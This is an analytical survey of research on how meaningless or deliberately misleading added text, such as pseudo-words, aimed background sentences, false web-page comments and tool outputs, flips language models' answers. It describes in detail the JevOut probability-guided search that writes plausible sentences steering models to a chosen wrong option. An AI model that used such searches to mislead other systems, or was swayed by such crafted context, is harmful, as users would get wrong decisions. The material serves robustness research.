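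The largest worst-tail loss was 53.2 points, for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA. Average change is total gains minus total losses, and Instability is their sum. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite had the highest Instability, 13.6 points, also on GPQA, but the gibberish mostly helped it. Its average change was +8.5 points, so its gains were about 11 points and its losses about 2.6. The average conceals very little in this case, or in that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA, which lost 5.9 points on average. The claim that steady averages conceal unsteady answers fits the OpenAI models best.

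One example is the sum 22 / 2 + 9, with the correct answer, 20, listed as option H. With nothing added, gpt-5.4 opened its reply with "A. 19", then worked out 11 + 9 = 20 in the explanation and corrected itself to H. With the pseudo-words before the question, it also opened with "A. 19", but wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept that answer. The model started with the wrong answer in both cases, so the difference was in whether it corrected itself.

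To classify the errors, the researchers had gpt-5.5 compare right and wrong replies to every question on which gpt-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62 per cent of the errors that appeared with the pseudo-words were mistakes in calculation or bookkeeping. Of the errors that disappeared, 37 per cent were calculation mistakes and 21 per cent came from answering a different question from the one posed. For example, with nothing added, gpt-5.4 chose Z as the vowel that lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, although Z is not a vowel. With the pseudo-words, it correctly chose E. On SimpleQA, nearly all the errors in both groups were wrong facts.

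### Different questions for different models

The questions affected by meaningless text mostly differ from model to model, which suggests that the questions are not fragile in themselves. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average question-by-question correlation between two models' changes was 0.00.

Noise can hide a real correlation between models, so Zhang and colleagues checked how consistent each model's changes were. They split each model's MMLU-Pro replies into random halves and found an average correlation of 0.73 between the halves. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have been measured as at least 0.22. The changes are reproducible, but they depend on the specific combination of model and question.

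The questions most affected overlap slightly between models. On MMLU-Pro, two models share roughly 8 of the 50 questions (a tenth of the set) on which each one's performance drops most, compared with 5 expected by chance. The overlap is similar for the tenth that improve most. This is probably because any model's performance can change on questions of medium difficulty, though the direction differs between models.

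The question matters more than the kind of text placed before it. When gpt-5.4 received random real tokens, random web pages or a series of unrelated questions and answers instead of pseudo-words, its changes on MMLU-Pro questions correlated at 0.37 on average between types of text. On both datasets tested this way, the unrelated questions and answers caused the most Instability, perhaps because they look most like the task.

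### Length, reasoning and training

Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause measurable Instability and worst-tail losses in both gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5. Longer contexts generally did more harm. The worst-tail loss kept growing up to 10,000 tokens for gpt-5.4 but levelled off after 100 tokens for gpt-5.5.

The length of the added text also changed which questions models did worse on. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000, so a long context does not simply amplify the effects of a short one.

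Meaningless text can shift the internal state of open models, which makes its effect on their answers less surprising. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured how far a model's internal state moves when worked examples precede a question, then replaced the examples with random tokens of the same length. Across 12 models, the random tokens produced between about a tenth and four-fifths of the movement. The size of the total movement did not predict whether the examples helped or hurt.

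Reasoning removes much of the instability. When Zhang and colleagues raised gpt-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low (about 130 reasoning tokens per question), both measures fell sharply on MMLU-Pro and came close to those of gpt-5.5. Further effort brought no steady improvement, and going from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail loss of either model. At high effort, gpt-5.4's calculation errors had almost disappeared, and its remaining failures came mostly from using wrong rules or misreading questions. The added text can also shorten the reasoning. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote about a fifth fewer reasoning tokens after the pseudo-words.

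Asking gpt-4.1, which does not reason by default, to think step by step had a similar effect. On MMLU-Pro, instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the worst-tail loss from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, the worst-tail loss fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, as one might expect when the errors are misremembered facts, which reasoning cannot correct. The large figures in the table therefore describe models that answer almost immediately. They overstate the risk for models that reason first, as most leading models now do on hard questions, but they still apply when developers turn reasoning off to save time or money.

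More training does not reliably make a model steadier. Zhang and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released versions from every stage of its training, on the older benchmark MMLU with 1,000 tokens of added text. They read the probability of the correct option directly, so this part of the work has no sampling noise. Both measures rose during pretraining as the model learned to answer the questions. They rose again in supervised fine-tuning, although accuracy changed only modestly, and again in the following stage, where the model learns from preferences between replies. Two other families show the same pattern:

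| Model | Instability, base version | Instability, after post-training | Worst-tail loss, base version | Worst-tail loss, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.7 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 21.3 |
| gemma-4-12B | 6.7 | 8.4 | 24.5 | 40.7 |

The choice of training data also seems to matter. Further training of one partly trained OLMo-3 checkpoint on general text and question-answering led to a worst-tail loss of 20.0 points, while training the same checkpoint on mathematics and code led to a loss of 16.1 points. Accuracy gains were similar. The comparison uses one training run for each data mix.

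Some of the rise after post-training may come from greater confidence. Suppose gibberish moves a base model's probability for the correct option from 0.6 to 0.4. If later training multiplies the log-odds by five, both with and without the gibberish, the probability moves from 0.88 to 0.12. The model changes its choice in both cases, but the measured loss grows from 20 percentage points to 77. Counting changes in the top option as well as measuring probabilities would separate greater fragility from greater confidence.

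By contrast, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that supervised fine-tuning reduces sensitivity to subtle changes in a prompt. However, they measured how much the contributions of combinations of input words to a model's output score change, rather than the chance of a correct answer. They also altered the prompt itself, rather than putting a thousand tokens in front of it. So far, the effect of fine-tuning appears to depend on both the change to the input and the measure used.

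### What uncertainty predicts

If neither the question nor the meaning of the text determines which answers change, the model's own uncertainty is a likely explanation. For each question, Zhang and colleagues calculated s(1 − s), where s is the model's chance of answering correctly with no added text. This value is highest when the model is right half the time. They compared it with the change in gpt-5.4's accuracy on all 1,690 questions.

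Uncertainty correlated strongly with the size of the change when the researchers first computed both from the same replies. Much of that correlation came from the noise floor, because the share of correct replies is noisier for uncertain questions. When they used separate replies for each quantity, the rank correlation fell to 0.21. That is modest, but they estimated that noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. The correlation was the same on a log-odds scale, so it does not arise merely because probabilities near 50 per cent can change more.

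Uncertainty partly predicted which answers were likely to change, but it was almost unrelated to whether they moved towards the truth. The measure gives the same score to a question the model gets right 90 per cent of the time and one it gets right 10 per cent of the time, although accuracy on the first has more room to fall. For that reason alone, an experimenter who tests only initially correct answers will see mostly losses. Ambiguity, as rated by three other models, predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

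Uncertainty also seems to matter when the options are reordered. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* finds that open models tend to change their answer after a reordering when the two leading options have nearly equal probabilities. Given one question that flips and one that does not, the one that flips has the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85 per cent of the time.

Conversely, a model with a definite procedure for reaching its answer can be almost unaffected by irrelevant text. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of game tokens and a 50 per cent chance of 20. They appended one of 31 irrelevant sentences, such as a remark that a financial adviser would review the answer. With the most extreme fifth of the variants excluded, the guaranteed amount at which GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini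 3.8 Flash switched to the safe option moved by no more than 0.001 tokens. For Claude Opus 5 it moved by 0.9. (One passage of the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but by the paper's own measurements it was the least stable.) Opus 5 also varied most when the researchers repeated the same prompt. They attribute the stability of newer models to calculating expected value, which gives the same result whatever text surrounds the numbers. The test uses a single gamble, so it is weak evidence about questions that have no formula.

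### What a meaningful pivot has to beat

If a few invented words can change some of a model's answers, a flip alone is weak evidence that the meaning of an added detail mattered, especially where the model had low confidence in its original answer. For example, when a diagnosis changes after someone adds a sentence about the patient's job, the job itself may not be the reason.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 per cent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer on 14.1 per cent. The difference is well within chance, so the first figure alone is not evidence that gender affected the answers.

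Measuring only how often answers change under repeated sampling would not have revealed this. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues changed the gender or the style of patients' messages and had two Llama models make triage decisions. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, the edit changed more answers than repetition alone did. But 12 of those 14 effects did not clearly exceed that of a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the tokens. Matching that share is important because, on one of the decisions, harmless paraphrasing flipped 6 per cent of answers when it altered 5 per cent of the tokens and 14 per cent when it altered 60 per cent. With only 100 patient messages, the comparison could have missed small effects, but it did detect large ones. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers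 and 96 per cent of the larger one's.

Random edits can replace paraphrases as the control. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each targeted swap in a case description with 20 random word substitutions of equal length in the same place. Its scoring is lenient because a flip counts in favour of the targeted swap even if 19 of the 20 random substitutions also flip the answer.

An experiment that searches through many texts needs a stronger control than one that tests a single edit, because a search will find some effective texts whatever they are about. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that never mention the task and instead use a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice. They generated 24 candidates, kept the best five, had a model vary them, and repeated this for three rounds before testing the best one on new questions. For Qwen3.5-27B,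 the instructions found this way gave an average accuracy of 73 per cent over seven benchmarks, against 60 per cent for a standard request to think step by step. Other searches found instructions that made models choose wrong answers, usually more effectively than a direct order to do so, although the researchers had asked for themes of misdirection in those searches. The best instructions were specific to a model and a benchmark, so their effect had little to do with what they mean to a human reader.

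A fair test of a decision pivot would therefore give meaningless text the same chances to change the answer. If a search tries 64 relevant sentences on each item, the control should try 64 irrelevant ones of the same length and select the best in the same way. Similarly, the deletion test for irreducibility should replace the removed phrase with filler of equal length. Otherwise the deletion also shortens the addition, and since length alone affects which answers change, the flip may disappear because of the shorter length rather than the lost meaning.

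The direction of a change is better evidence than its size that the model responded to the meaning of the added text. There is no reason to expect gibberish to favour one particular wrong option, but a relevant detail may, so a flip to the option that detail supports is stronger evidence than a flip to any wrong answer. Direction can also reveal an effect that causes few flips. When Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether short biographies described professors or nurses, changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, but gender swaps changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did.

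## Ordinary background details that redirect a choice

*JevOut*, the study by Xu and colleagues that produced the climate-ethics flip, measures how often ordinary background details can steer a model towards one particular wrong option. In its main result, short, natural-looking additions redirected 61.4 to 73.2 per cent of the answers that four models had initially got right, depending on the model. An answer counted as redirected if any one of up to 64 additions worked. A single background sentence misleads the same models far less often.

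### Four models and one fixed wrong option

Jev 1.13 is a commercial service from TypeSafe AI. Von is a much smaller decision model with 395 million parameters. The other two, OpenSourceJev and "plain Qwen", share the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. OpenSourceJev turns it into a decision model, and for plain Qwen the researchers read the probabilities the model gives to numbered options.

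The items come from seven datasets, with 100 from each:

- exam questions (MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA)
- murder mysteries and other puzzles told as stories (MuSR)
- stories that test social understanding (ToMBench)
- legal arguments from the European Court of Human Rights (LAR-ECHR)
- reading questions with several correct answers (SATA-Bench)
- conversations in which an assistant must choose the next software tool (BFCL)

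Each model first answered all 700 items unchanged, and the researchers kept only the items it answered correctly. Jev had 508 such items, OpenSourceJev and Von had 328 each, and plain Qwen had 285. For each item, the researchers then fixed the target as the wrong option with the highest initial probability.

An addition consists of one to four sentences. It goes before an exam question, between the sentences of a passage, or inside the user's last message in a conversation. The original wording, the options and their order stay the same. The outcome measure is the Targeted Flip Rate (TFR) after at most B tested additions per item:

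TFR(B) = initially correct items on which at least one of the B additions made the model choose the target, divided by all initially correct items

The language model Gemma 4 12B is given the item, the correct answer and the target, and writes a background sentence meant to make the target more plausible without making it correct. A separate run of Gemma, which is not given the target, checks that the sentence fits and that the correct answer is still correct. Only sentences that pass go to the model under test. That model returns a probability for every option. These probabilities show which unsuccessful additions came closest, and the search extends those more often. The search runs for up to four rounds of 16.

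On 140 of Jev's items, the search flipped 63.6 per cent when guided by Jev's probabilities and 56.4 per cent when guided only by whether Jev had chosen the target. A service that hid its probabilities would therefore be only slightly harder to mislead in this way.

### One attempt or sixty-four

For comparison, the researchers added a single sentence, either neutral or aimed, to each item. Gemma wrote the neutral sentences without being given the target or any instruction to favour a wrong option. It wrote the aimed sentences under the same instructions as in the search. All figures are percentages of initially correct items that flipped to the target.

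| Model | One neutral sentence | One aimed sentence | Up to 64 additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 2.2 | 16.9 | 61.4 |
| OpenSourceJev | 6.4 | 16.2 | 72.6 |
| Von | 7.6 | 21.6 | 73.2 |
| Plain Qwen | 8.4 | 18.6 | 64.9 |

The neutral column is the closest estimate here of how often a stray detail would flip a choice in ordinary use. For Jev, a neutral sentence flipped 11 of 508 items, while an aimed sentence flipped 86 of the same items. Both tests allowed one attempt, so the number of attempts cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence that the content of the sentence matters.

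Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SystemOneBias*, also tested background that nobody had optimised. They took tasks that include images and appended one, two or four records from unrelated tasks. On average, this changed 8.7 per cent of the answers of eight decision models, and 9.6 per cent of Jev's. These rates are higher than the 2.2 per cent that *JevOut* reports for Jev partly because they include every change of answer, even corrections, whereas *JevOut* counts only moves from the correct answer to one particular wrong one. Adding more records made little difference. Averaged over all 13 models in the study, one record changed 11.6 per cent of answers and four changed 11.1 per cent.

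The jump from the second column of the *JevOut* table to the third depends heavily on the number of attempts. As in the CatAttack calculation, if each of k independent attempts has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of flipping the answer to any given item (p = 0.02), 64 attempts would flip about 73 per cent of items (1 − 0.98^64). That equals the highest rate in the table, so a high flip rate after 64 attempts can result from a very low rate per attempt.

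It is also compatible with a high rate per attempt that applies only to some items, which is closer to what happened with Jev. For each attempt on an item, Xu and colleagues generated a single aimed sentence, always starting from the original text and with no information about how earlier sentences had done. After 64 attempts, 48.0 per cent of the 508 items had flipped. If every item had the 16.9 per cent chance measured with one aimed sentence, 64 independent attempts would have flipped practically all of them.

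| Sentences tested per item | Items flipped, observed | Items flipped, if all were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 30.5 | 60.9 |
| 16 | 39.6 | 97.7 |
| 64 | 48.0 | over 99.9 |

(The first row is higher than 16.9 partly because this search replaced sentences that failed the automatic check, while the one-sentence test counted them as failures.)

Vulnerability is therefore concentrated in some items, which flip at almost any push towards the target, while about half did not flip in 64 attempts. A beta distribution with parameters 0.10 and 0.38 fits the spread in each item's chance of flipping per attempt, and reproduces every observed rate in the table to within a percentage point. Under this distribution, about half the items have less than a 1 per cent chance of flipping per attempt.

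Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the same kind of curve in two other settings, repeated attempts to solve mathematics problems and repeated attempts to make a model break its safety rules. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all problems improves much more slowly if enough of them have a tiny chance of success, because those problems remain after the easy ones are solved. In Jev's case, each doubling of the number of sentences from 4 to 64 flipped 6 to 8 per cent of the items that had not yet flipped. If that pattern continued, even 1,000 sentences per item would flip only about 60 per cent of all items.

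The full search reached 61.4 per cent, 13.4 points more than independent sentences. It had no advantage during the first 16 attempts, when it also wrote single sentences from scratch (40.4 against 39.6 per cent). Its later gains come from guidance by earlier results and the ability to combine sentences, both of which the independent attempts lacked. Guidance by probabilities added about 7 points in the test on 140 items, so combining sentences may account for much of the rest.

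The study did not test 64 neutral sentences per item, the control needed for its headline comparison. Over 64 attempts, Jev's neutral rate of 2.2 per cent could end up anywhere from 2.2 per cent, if the same 11 items flipped every time, to 76 per cent, if all items were equally vulnerable. Comparing 61.4 with 2.2 per cent mixes the effect of aiming at a wrong option with that of trying 64 times. The fair comparisons are 16.9 with 2.2 per cent, which isolates the effect of aiming, and 48.0 with 16.9 per cent, which shows roughly what repetition adds.

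Chance variation in Jev's replies explains little of the result. The researchers resubmitted 100 cases. In 94 of them, the flip recurred and Jev answered the original item correctly at least eight times out of ten.

### Confident answers and short additions

Uncertain answers flipped most easily, as they did with meaningless text. The search flipped 87.6 per cent of the items on which Jev had initially given the correct option a probability below 0.7. It flipped 45.5 per cent (132 of 290) of those that started at 0.9 or above, and the corresponding rates for the other three models were between 59.3 and 67.3 per cent.

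A flip is harder to justify when the model was confident in its original answer. A background detail may be weak evidence for a wrong option, and a reader who was nearly undecided could reasonably change their answer because of it. But in the climate-ethics case, Jev initially gave the correct option 97 times the probability of the target, and after one added sentence it gave the target the higher probability. That change would be reasonable only if the sentence were over a hundred times as likely to appear if the target were correct as if the original answer were. A remark about later generations in a question on climate ethics is far weaker evidence than that.

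Jev often gave its wrong choices a high probability. On 45.1 per cent of its initially correct items, at least one addition gave the target a probability of 0.7 or more. Software that passes a case to a slower model only when the top probability falls below 0.7 would accept all of those errors. The search makes such confident errors more likely, because it stops early only after a round with a flip at that level. But they also occur without a search. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, put a fixed false comment on simulated web pages and had decision models choose which button to click. When the comment stated a false result, such as that 2 is greater than 3, Jev 1.13 failed 838 of the 1,365 tasks it had solved without the comment. In 75 per cent of those errors, it gave its choice a probability of at least 0.8.

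Much of the effect remains even when the additions must be short. The table gives the percentage of initially correct items for which the search found a successful addition within each length limit.

| Model | One sentence | At most 32 words | At most 64 words | Any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 41.5 | 40.9 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| OpenSourceJev | 53.0 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Von | 55.8 | 56.4 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
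| Plain Qwen | 43.9 | 45.3 | 58.2 | 64.9 |

These figures are lower bounds because most of the search's later attempts used longer additions. The independent attempts on Jev, which used one sentence each, flipped 48.0 per cent of items, compared with 41.5 per cent in the table.

Rates also varied between datasets. On Jev, the search flipped 40.0 per cent of the legal items, 45.8 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions, and 85.7 per cent of the tool choices. The tool-choice figure needs particular caution because the added sentence becomes part of what the user says, so the assistant has more reason to assume it is relevant than it would in an exam question.

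Some of the answers counted as initially correct were probably lucky guesses. Von got 16 of the 100 SuperGPQA questions right, and guessing alone would get about ten right because the questions usually have about ten options. If Von knew some answers and guessed the rest, roughly nine of its 16 were luck. The search flipped all 16, but a model loses little by changing an answer it had no basis for. Neutral sentences also flipped an unusually high share of the small models' correct answers on this dataset, between 12.5 and 25.0 per cent. SATA-Bench is lenient in another way, because the researchers converted each item into yes-or-no questions about its options. Jev answered only 42 of the 100 items completely correctly, but 96 of the 100 contributed a question that counts as initially correct.

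Jev's results are the most informative of the four because it answered 83 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 18 to 33 per cent for the other three.

### From one model to another

An addition that works only by exploiting a quirk of one model should have little effect on another. To test this, Xu and colleagues took one addition per item from the search on each model and gave it, unchanged, to the other models that had answered the item correctly. They counted a flip only if the second model chose the same target. Where the search had failed, they used the addition that had come closest, so the rates include additions from failed searches as well as successful ones.

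Additions found by searching on one model flipped 21.1 to 31.2 per cent of items on models that do not share its weights. Between OpenSourceJev and plain Qwen, which do share weights, the rates were 44.2 and 47.8 per cent. Each rate reflects a single attempt per item on the second model. The rates are somewhat higher than the 16.2 to 21.6 per cent for a freshly written aimed sentence, though the items differ and some transferred additions have several sentences. An addition selected for its effect on one model is therefore a little more effective on others than a freshly written one, but most of the search's success is specific to the model it ran on. The additions from Jev flipped 31.2 per cent of items on OpenSourceJev, whereas a search on OpenSourceJev itself flipped 72.6 per cent of its initially correct items.

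The yes-or-no items inflate some of these averages, because a model that changes its answer on them can only switch to the target answer. Without SATA-Bench, the rate from Jev to OpenSourceJev falls from 31.2 to 22.2 per cent.

Even the lower figure differs from the results with pseudo-words, where one model's changes did not predict another's. That the models tend to move towards the same wrong option suggests they respond to something in the content. Successful additions also appear to share patterns that a writer of additions can learn. Gemma's first attempt flipped 16.1 per cent of Jev's items before further training on successful additions for other items, and 21.9 per cent afterwards.

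The additions may affect several models because many models have learned the same associations, such as a link between certain words and a certain answer. Or the additions may be real evidence for the target, in which case the models would have good reason to respond to them. Determining which explanation is correct requires checking the additions themselves.

### Whether the correct answer stayed correct

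Gemma's automatic check is a weak safeguard because Gemma also writes the sentences. Xu and colleagues therefore had three people judge a random sample of 250 successful additions, spread across the datasets and the four models. They mixed in 100 additions that had passed the automatic check but had not caused a targeted flip. The annotators did not know the target, the model's answer or which additions had succeeded. They judged whether each addition fitted naturally, whether the original answer was still the only correct one, and whether the addition introduced evidence that changed the answer. An addition counted as valid if a majority found it acceptable on all three criteria.

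By this standard, 91.6 per cent of the successful additions and 93.0 per cent of the unsuccessful ones were valid. The annotators agreed well, scoring between 0.72 and 0.79 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The unsuccessful additions are an important control, because a search for errors tends to collect items whose correct answer has changed. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) made a similar check before *JevOut*. People replaced words in texts to make software misjudge whether the text was positive or negative. Only 58 per cent of the successful versions kept their original sentiment, compared with 90 per cent of the unsuccessful ones, so many of the apparent errors were correct readings of a text whose meaning had changed. For an algorithm doing the same job, the figures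 were 86 and 98 per cent.

*JevOut* shows no such gap. The search tested an average of about 42 additions per item. If about 7 per cent were invalid, as among the unsuccessful ones, a typical item had about three invalid additions, any of which could have produced its flip. But invalid additions do not make up a much larger share of the successes, as they would if they were much more effective than valid ones. With samples of this size, though, the share of valid additions could still be several percentage points lower among successful additions than among unsuccessful ones.

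Correcting for the invalid cases lowers the headline rates only moderately. Multiplying each model's rate by 0.916 changes the range from 61 to 73 per cent to about 56 to 67 per cent. This probably overcorrects, because an item with one invalid successful addition may also have a valid one. It also assumes that the share of invalid additions is the same for every model and dataset, and the published results do not report those shares separately.

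A more serious limit is that the annotators may not have been qualified to judge every item. Deciding whether a graduate-level exam question still has only one correct answer can take a specialist, and Xu and colleagues do not state the annotators' expertise. The annotators also assessed whether a given answer remained correct, which is easier than answering the question themselves. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), readers had to choose the label themselves, and they chose correctly for 71.9 per cent of altered texts and 88.8 per cent of the originals. An equivalent test of the *JevOut* items would have people answer some with the addition and some without it. If the additions also misled people, the flips would be weaker evidence of a flaw specific to models.

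Valid additions could still favour the target, because Gemma had instructions to make it more plausible and the annotators' criteria allowed evidence for it as long as the correct answer stayed the same. Such additions can justify some change in the probabilities, but not choosing the target when the original answer was well supported. The 45.5 per cent rate on Jev's confident answers is therefore more informative than the overall figure.

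### From fast decisions to reasoning models

None of the four models in *JevOut* reasons before answering, and three of them are tiny by current standards. Capability seems to help somewhat, since Jev flipped less often than each of the smaller models on the items that both had initially answered correctly. In the comparison with Von, for example, Jev still flipped on 58.6 per cent of these items, against 73.5 per cent for Von.

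Training a model to make fast decisions does not cause this weakness. Li, Wang and colleagues found that irrelevant records changed 14.9 per cent of answers from general-purpose models with their reasoning turned off, compared with 8.7 per cent for the decision models, most of which were built from those same models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which tests decision models as judges of other models' answers, found that the best of them match GPT-5.6 without reasoning when comparing two answers. Comparisons with text-writing models of the same size indicated that a 4-billion-parameter decision model's remaining errors in judging correctness came from its lack of reasoning, not its size. Decision models may therefore be a fair guide to larger models that answer without reasoning.

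A little reasoning can considerably reduce the errors that misleading text causes. Li, Wu and colleagues compared Luna Decisions, a decision model from OpenAI, with GPT-6 Luna, a general model built on the same base. They used 48 of their web-page tasks, each with two misleading versions: one stated a false result, and the other claimed that the numbers on the page meant something else. Both models were instructed to weigh outside comments cautiously. GPT-6 Luna, at low reasoning effort (under 30 reasoning tokens on average), answered 95.8 per cent of the misleading pages correctly, compared with 38.5 per cent for Luna Decisions.

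Reasoning does not account for all of that difference. The table shows the percentage of the time each version chose the wrong button that the comment was meant to promote.

| Version | Standard instructions | Told to weigh comments cautiously |
|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | 35.4 | 19.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning effort | 16.7 | 4.2 |

More than half of the improvement in each column comes from switching from the decision model to the general one, before any reasoning is added. Reasoning then cuts the remaining errors by half or more, but it raises the average response time from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds under the cautious instruction.

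These tasks favour reasoning more than *JevOut* does, because the comments are false and a model can expose them with a line of arithmetic. A true or harmless background detail contains no mistake to find, so the model has to recognise that the detail does not bear on the answer. The evidence that reasoning helps with such details is more mixed. Low reasoning effort removed much of the instability that Zhang and colleagues measured with meaningless text. But in *DAGGER* (2026), which adds irrelevant quantities to mathematics problems, reasoning models still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points of accuracy, though other models did worse. The best of these reasoning models was Qwen3-8B, which is small by the standards of late 2026. The Adaptive Distraction search also sharply cut the scores of larger general models, so size alone does not protect a model against a passage written for a particular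 question.

The *JevOut* rates therefore apply best to models that answer immediately, as they do in many routers and automated assistants. The rates are probably too high for a large model that reasons first, but by an unknown amount, because a search can also adapt its additions to the model's reasoning.

They may also soon be out of date, even for Jev. Li, Wu and colleagues tested both version 1.13, which *JevOut* used, and its successor, 1.14. Comments that stated a false result misled the older version on 62.5 per cent of tasks and the newer one on 18.9 per cent. But comments that reinterpreted the numbers on the page misled the newer version more often, on 70.6 per cent of tasks compared with 60.7 per cent for the older one.

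## The same misleading clue presented in different ways

Many language models can run code or search an encyclopedia while they work on a question. The tool's result is added to the context in a frame, the wording that presents information and indicates its source. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how tool results lead models to abandon correct answers, and whether the frame affects how readily they do so.

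One of its examples involves C(85, 82), the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. Before any tool call, the model assigned a probability of 0.99995 to the correct option, which combined more than one statement. It then ran Python, which correctly returned 98,770 for both C(85, 82) and C(85, 3). Despite this correct output, the model switched to a narrower option that gave only the number.

Losses like this are exceptions. *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, an earlier version of the same paper, reported that models with tools consistently outperformed models without them across nine kinds of reasoning. In the current version's main data, a tool call raised the probability of the correct answer by 17.2 percentage points on average. Tool calls do harm mostly when the model's answer was already right.

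### A weighted average of two opinions

Zhao and colleagues describe a model's response to a tool as a compromise between two opinions, the model's own and the one the tool result supports. A number λ between 0 and 1, the authority weight, sets how far the model moves towards the tool:

revised log-odds = prior log-odds + λ × (external log-odds − prior log-odds)

The model ignores the tool at λ = 0 and fully adopts the tool's opinion at λ = 1. The formula comes from finding the revised belief that is as close as possible to both opinions, where λ is the relative importance of the tool's.

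Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling. It gives extreme opinions more influence than ordinary averaging does. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), pooling probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5 with equal weight gives about 0.03, whereas their ordinary average is 0.25.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and the tool result implies a probability of only 0.2. The log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39, a gap of 3.58. With λ = 0.5, the revised log-odds are 0.41, a probability of 0.60, so the model keeps its answer. With λ = 0.7, they are −0.31, a probability of 0.42. The correct answer's probability drops below one half once λ exceeds 2.20 / 3.58, or about 0.61. With a prior of 0.99, λ would have to exceed 0.77.

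The paper's main theorem concerns the best value of λ. It measures the cost of a revision by the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct answer ends up with, and it lets the tool's support for that answer vary from one result to the next. If p is the prior probability of the correct answer, then as λ rises from zero the cost begins to change at the rate

(1 − p) × (prior log-odds − average external log-odds)

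The loss curve bends only upwards, so if it does not fall at the start, it never falls. Some deference to the tool therefore helps if the prior log-odds are lower than the average external log-odds. Otherwise, the best weight is zero, and the model should not defer at all.

This result has three limits. The condition concerns the log-odds of the correct answer, so checking it requires the answer key, since a model can assign 0.9 to a wrong option. The theorem also sets one weight in advance for everything the tool might return, so it does not imply that a confident model should disregard a result that plainly exposes a mistake. Finally, the theorem depends on averaging, under which a tool that supports the correct answer at 0.8 lowers a prior of 0.9, even though both favour the same answer. Treating the tool as independent evidence would mean adding the two log-odds, which gives 0.97.

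Measurements disagree on whether models average in this way. If they do, comparing revised with prior log-odds over many questions should show a weight on the prior of 1 − λ, which is less than 1. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they tested. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, appended hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to exam questions and sampled 200 to 500 replies per question from each of three small reasoning models. Over the middle range of probabilities, they found a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, meaning that the models kept the prior almost in full, and the hint added roughly the same amount to the log-odds regardless of the prior.

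Kawada and Kellis measured probabilities at the point where the answer appears, while Guo and colleagues counted final answers after written reasoning. The two studies also used different kinds of evidence. Either difference could explain the conflict between them, so the authority-weight formula is better treated as one possible description than as an established law.

### Correct answers lost after a tool call

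To test their account, Zhao and colleagues first examined ordinary tool use. In the main run, Qwen3-Coder-30B answered multiple-choice questions from four collections, with access to Python and a Wikipedia search. Before and after each tool call, the researchers made the model choose an option letter without further reasoning and recorded the probability of the correct letter. This gave 84,347 before-and-after pairs.

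They had no direct measure of how strongly a tool result supported the correct answer, so they used the average probability of the correct answer after the tool call in comparable cases. These cases came from the same collection and the same point in a run, and had a similar prior. The model's prior was stronger than this average in 13,756 cases, and 15.2 per cent of those were harmful flips, compared with 0.5 per cent of the other 70,591 cases.

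Much of that contrast comes from how the comparison works. The percentages are shares of all cases, including those in which the model was already wrong and had no correct answer to abandon. The correct option started below 0.05 in about 80 per cent of cases, and those make up at least three-quarters of the second group. The stand-in also contributes to the contrast because it is an average of where similar cases ended up, and a case that starts above that average will tend to fall, whatever the cause.

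One possible cause is regression to the mean. A reading that is high partly by luck tends to fall the next time, as it does when a question is merely repeated. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues kept each case's prior but gave it the change in log-odds from another case in the same collection, at the same point in a run. They repeated this shuffle 1,000 times and counted how often the probability of the correct answer fell from above 0.5 to below it. The table gives the percentages.

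| Cases | Observed | Shuffled | Shuffled among questions of similar difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior stronger than estimated support | 15.33 | 6.09 | 10.19 |
| Prior of 0.8 or above | 16.32 | 5.52 | 10.32 |

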